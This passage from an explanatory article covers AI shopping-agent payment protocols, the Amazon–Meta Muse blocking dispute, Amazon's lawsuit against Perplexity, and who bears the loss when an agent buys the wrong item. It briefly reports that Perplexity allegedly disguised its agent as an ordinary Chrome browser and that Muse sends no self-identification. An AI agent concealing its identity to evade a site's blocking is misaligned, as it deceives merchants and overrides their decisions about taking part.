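Version 0.2 does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so Dana's assistant could not hand her mandate to the travel agency's agent to use at the airline. The agency would have to act as the merchant and sell her the ticket itself, and it would need a separate arrangement with the airline.

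Even the amounts in AP2 mandates can be misunderstood in the way that FIPA's language could not prevent. AP2 defines a price limit as a whole number of cents, and its sample mandate writes $200 as 20000. But the example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50, and the budget condition, with an example of 1000.00, does not specify a unit. One company might read that budget as $1,000 and another as $10.

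### Which agent, which person, which purchase

The card networks have their own protocols. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol is mainly for recognising the agent, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is mainly for establishing what the consumer authorised. A merchant needs to do both. EMVCo, which manages the specifications for chip cards, cites Verifiable Intent as an existing source of cryptographic assurance.

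Neither a credit card nor a passkey login is enough to show who approved a purchase. At a FIDO conference covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026), Frances Zelazny of the identity company Prove pointed out that credit cards are not strongly tied to an identity. Dominic Forrest of iProov, which sells identity checks, worried that an agent could show it logged in with a valid passkey even though nobody had verified the specific purchase.

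| Scheme | Main question | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | Which agent is this? | A recognised agent misunderstands its user |
| AP2's user credential | Which person approved? | The person approves something they have misread |
| Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and AP2's mandates | Which purchase did the person authorise? | The authorization itself contains a mistake |
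| EMVCo's proposed Intent Services | Is the authorization still valid, and how much is left? | A participant doesn't check the shared record |

EMVCo published its proposal as a draft in September 2026 and invited comments until the end of that month. Under the draft, companies would register a consumer's authorization with a shared service and look it up before, during and after a purchase. The proposal is aimed at cases such as subscriptions and cumulative budgets, where a signature alone does not show how much the agent has already spent. A shared record could stop two travel agencies from each spending the same €600, if both payments go through companies that check it. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information.

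American Express released its own framework, Intent Intelligence, on 13 October. According to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026), the customer approves instructions such as a merchant and a maximum budget. The agent then uses proof of that approval to get a payment credential that replaces the card number. This lets the card issuer see the instructions before the purchase, whereas under AP2 it may see only the payment side. American Express said the framework had no live integrations yet. According to PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), any one protocol is unlikely to win, so merchants may have to support several.

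### Recognising another network's checks

In September 2026, Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Ant International announced a shared "Know-Your-Agent" framework. According to Biometric Update's *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, the companies will use common certification requirements and link each agent to a validated operator, cardholder or organisation. They will continue monitoring agents after certification, using signals about the agents' identity and transactions.

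Each network will still verify agents and make decisions itself. Visa could therefore refuse an agent that Mastercard had accepted, much as recognition does not pass automatically between authorities in Fernandez's protocol. But the companies also promise to reduce duplicate checks of agents' identities, which requires networks to sometimes rely on each other's checks.

Visa can reasonably rely on Mastercard's certification of an agent if it knows what Mastercard tested and decides that those tests are enough for the purchase. This reliance becomes implicit trust if Visa's software treats a Mastercard certificate as Visa's own approval. For example, Mastercard might certify an agent that buys groceries, and the operator might later give it a new model and let it book flights. Mastercard's monitoring might reveal a problem within days, but Visa would be protected only if Mastercard passed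 on the warning or Visa's own monitoring caught the change.

A merchant has less access to the evidence than either network. It may receive a signal that an agent is certified without seeing who tested the agent or when. The certificate also wouldn't oblige the merchant to sell to the agent, which was the point in dispute between Amazon and Meta.

### Amazon and Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can shop, fill in forms and send email, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from the service. Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on the night of 20 September, according to *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (The Business Times, 2026). Customers who sent Muse to the site saw a warning that an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions of use they had accepted.

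Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself with a short text in its web requests, and Muse does not send one. Amazon therefore had to recognise Muse by its traffic patterns, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. The article compares the required text to stating one's name at an unmonitored door, since any program can copy it. A signed request would be better evidence of identity. But an agent that identifies itself is easier to block, so its developer has a reason to leave it unidentified unless the shop promises something in return.

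**Customer credentials.** Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details, and can open account pages and order histories when a user tells it to. Meta replies that the details are kept in secure storage and Muse can use them without seeing them. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* describes Meta's other safeguards. Muse runs in a virtual machine, asks the user before sensitive actions, and needs approval from a monitoring agent called Sentinel before sending anything online.

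Both accounts could be true, because Meta describes what the model can read and Amazon objects to what Meta keeps. Storing many customers' passwords would put Meta in a position like Drift's, with the added problem that a password, unlike an OAuth token, usually gives access to the whole account.

Amazon's spokesperson argued that any service buying from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part. She said that food-delivery apps and online travel agencies normally ask businesses to opt in. Amazon's own Buy for Me feature, which shops on other companies' sites, identifies itself and lets brands opt out, but this is a weaker standard than asking them to opt in.

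Amazon also has a commercial reason to block rival agents, because they could send customers to other shops and cost it sales and advertising revenue. Its security concerns may still be valid. *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the block as part of a wider fight over who controls the relationship with the customer.

Payment mandates would not settle this dispute. According to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Muse pays with a single-use card from Link, a Stripe payment service. The card limits what a thief can do with its number, but doesn't show the merchant what the customer asked for. AP2 would provide that evidence, but only if Amazon chose to sign baskets for Muse.

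### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon had already gone to court over a similar agent in November 2025, when it sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said Perplexity had broken an earlier agreement to pause the feature and had disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon's site, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had violated the US computer-hacking law.

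The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on 4 August. The central reason was that Perplexity's users, rather than Perplexity itself, had "accessed" Amazon through the agent, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reports that the court added that a ban would "impair consumer choice". Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

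The decision concerned only a temporary order, and the lawsuit continues in the lower court. Amazon can still bring claims based on its terms of use, and nothing in the decision as reported stops it from blocking an agent by technical means, as it did with Muse ten days after the September ruling. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* explains that the court relied on Comet needing the user's direction to use Amazon. That reasoning might not cover an agent that decides by itself when to shop.

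### A valid purchase of the wrong shoes

The court treated the user as the person who visits the shop, but did not decide who pays when the agent buys the wrong thing. AP2's sample purchase shows how an agent can make that mistake. The agent has permission to buy "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" shoes for up to $200. The size, women's 9, appears in the product code but not in the title.

Suppose the buyer, Dana, wears a size 8 and tells her agent to buy the shoes in her size when they go on sale at noon. The agent takes the size from an old order, which was a gift for her sister, and puts the code for a size 9 in the open mandate. The trusted surface shows Dana the title, the shop and the price limit. She confirms with her fingerprint and goes into a meeting.

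At noon the shop signs a basket containing one pair in women's size 9 for $199. The agent signs the closed mandates. The credential provider confirms that the shop is correct and the price is under the limit. The shop confirms that the product code is on Dana's list and the quantity is one. The processor matches the payment to the basket, and everyone issues a valid receipt.

The shop's signed description states the size in words, but it arrives after Dana has left. If she had been there, she would have seen "Women's 9" before approving. She might also have caught the mistake if the trusted surface had spelled out the code, or if the shop had questioned the order and asked for her to return.

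### Who bears the loss

AP2 provides evidence for the card networks, which decide disputes under their own rules, but it does not assign the loss. The records would point to different parties depending on the mistake.

| What went wrong | What the records show | Who looks responsible |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sends a size 7 | The signed basket lists a 9 | The shop |
| The shop accepts a code that is not on Dana's list | The code fails her conditions | The shop |
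| The credential provider releases $240 | The amount exceeds her limit | The credential provider |
| The agent puts the wrong size in the mandate | Every record agrees on a 9 | Dana, at first |

In Dana's case the records protect the shop, because her signed approval makes it hard to argue that she did not authorise the purchase. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the FIDO conference that legal protection against agents' fraudulent purchases currently comes from credit card regulations, but nobody defrauded Dana. Her simplest remedy is the sample shop's 30-day return policy. If she had bought a non-refundable flight, she would probably have to seek compensation from the company that provided the agent.

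Her claim against that company would be uncertain. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. This suggests that a business cannot blame its own software, but the ruling may not help Dana because her agent was working for her when it chose the size. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper proposes registering each agent to a legal person, which would let Dana identify whom to pursue but would not settle whether her claim would succeed.

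American Express has promised to cover some of these losses "in the future". The customer must have authorised a registered agent, the agent must have sent the customer's authenticated instructions to American Express, and the customer must first try to return the goods where possible. ABC Money reports that the full terms are still to come, so it isn't clear whether Dana would qualify. If the company compares the purchase with her authenticated instructions, the two will match, because the agent made its mistake before she approved them.

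Claims may also fail when the instruction is subjective, and American Express gives "best" as one example. If Dana had asked for the best flight to Lisbon, the company could not easily have told whether the agent chose badly or she just had different tastes. A customer who wants cover would do better to state the date, the price limit and whether the fare must be refundable, and to approve the final basket herself if she cannot return the purchase.
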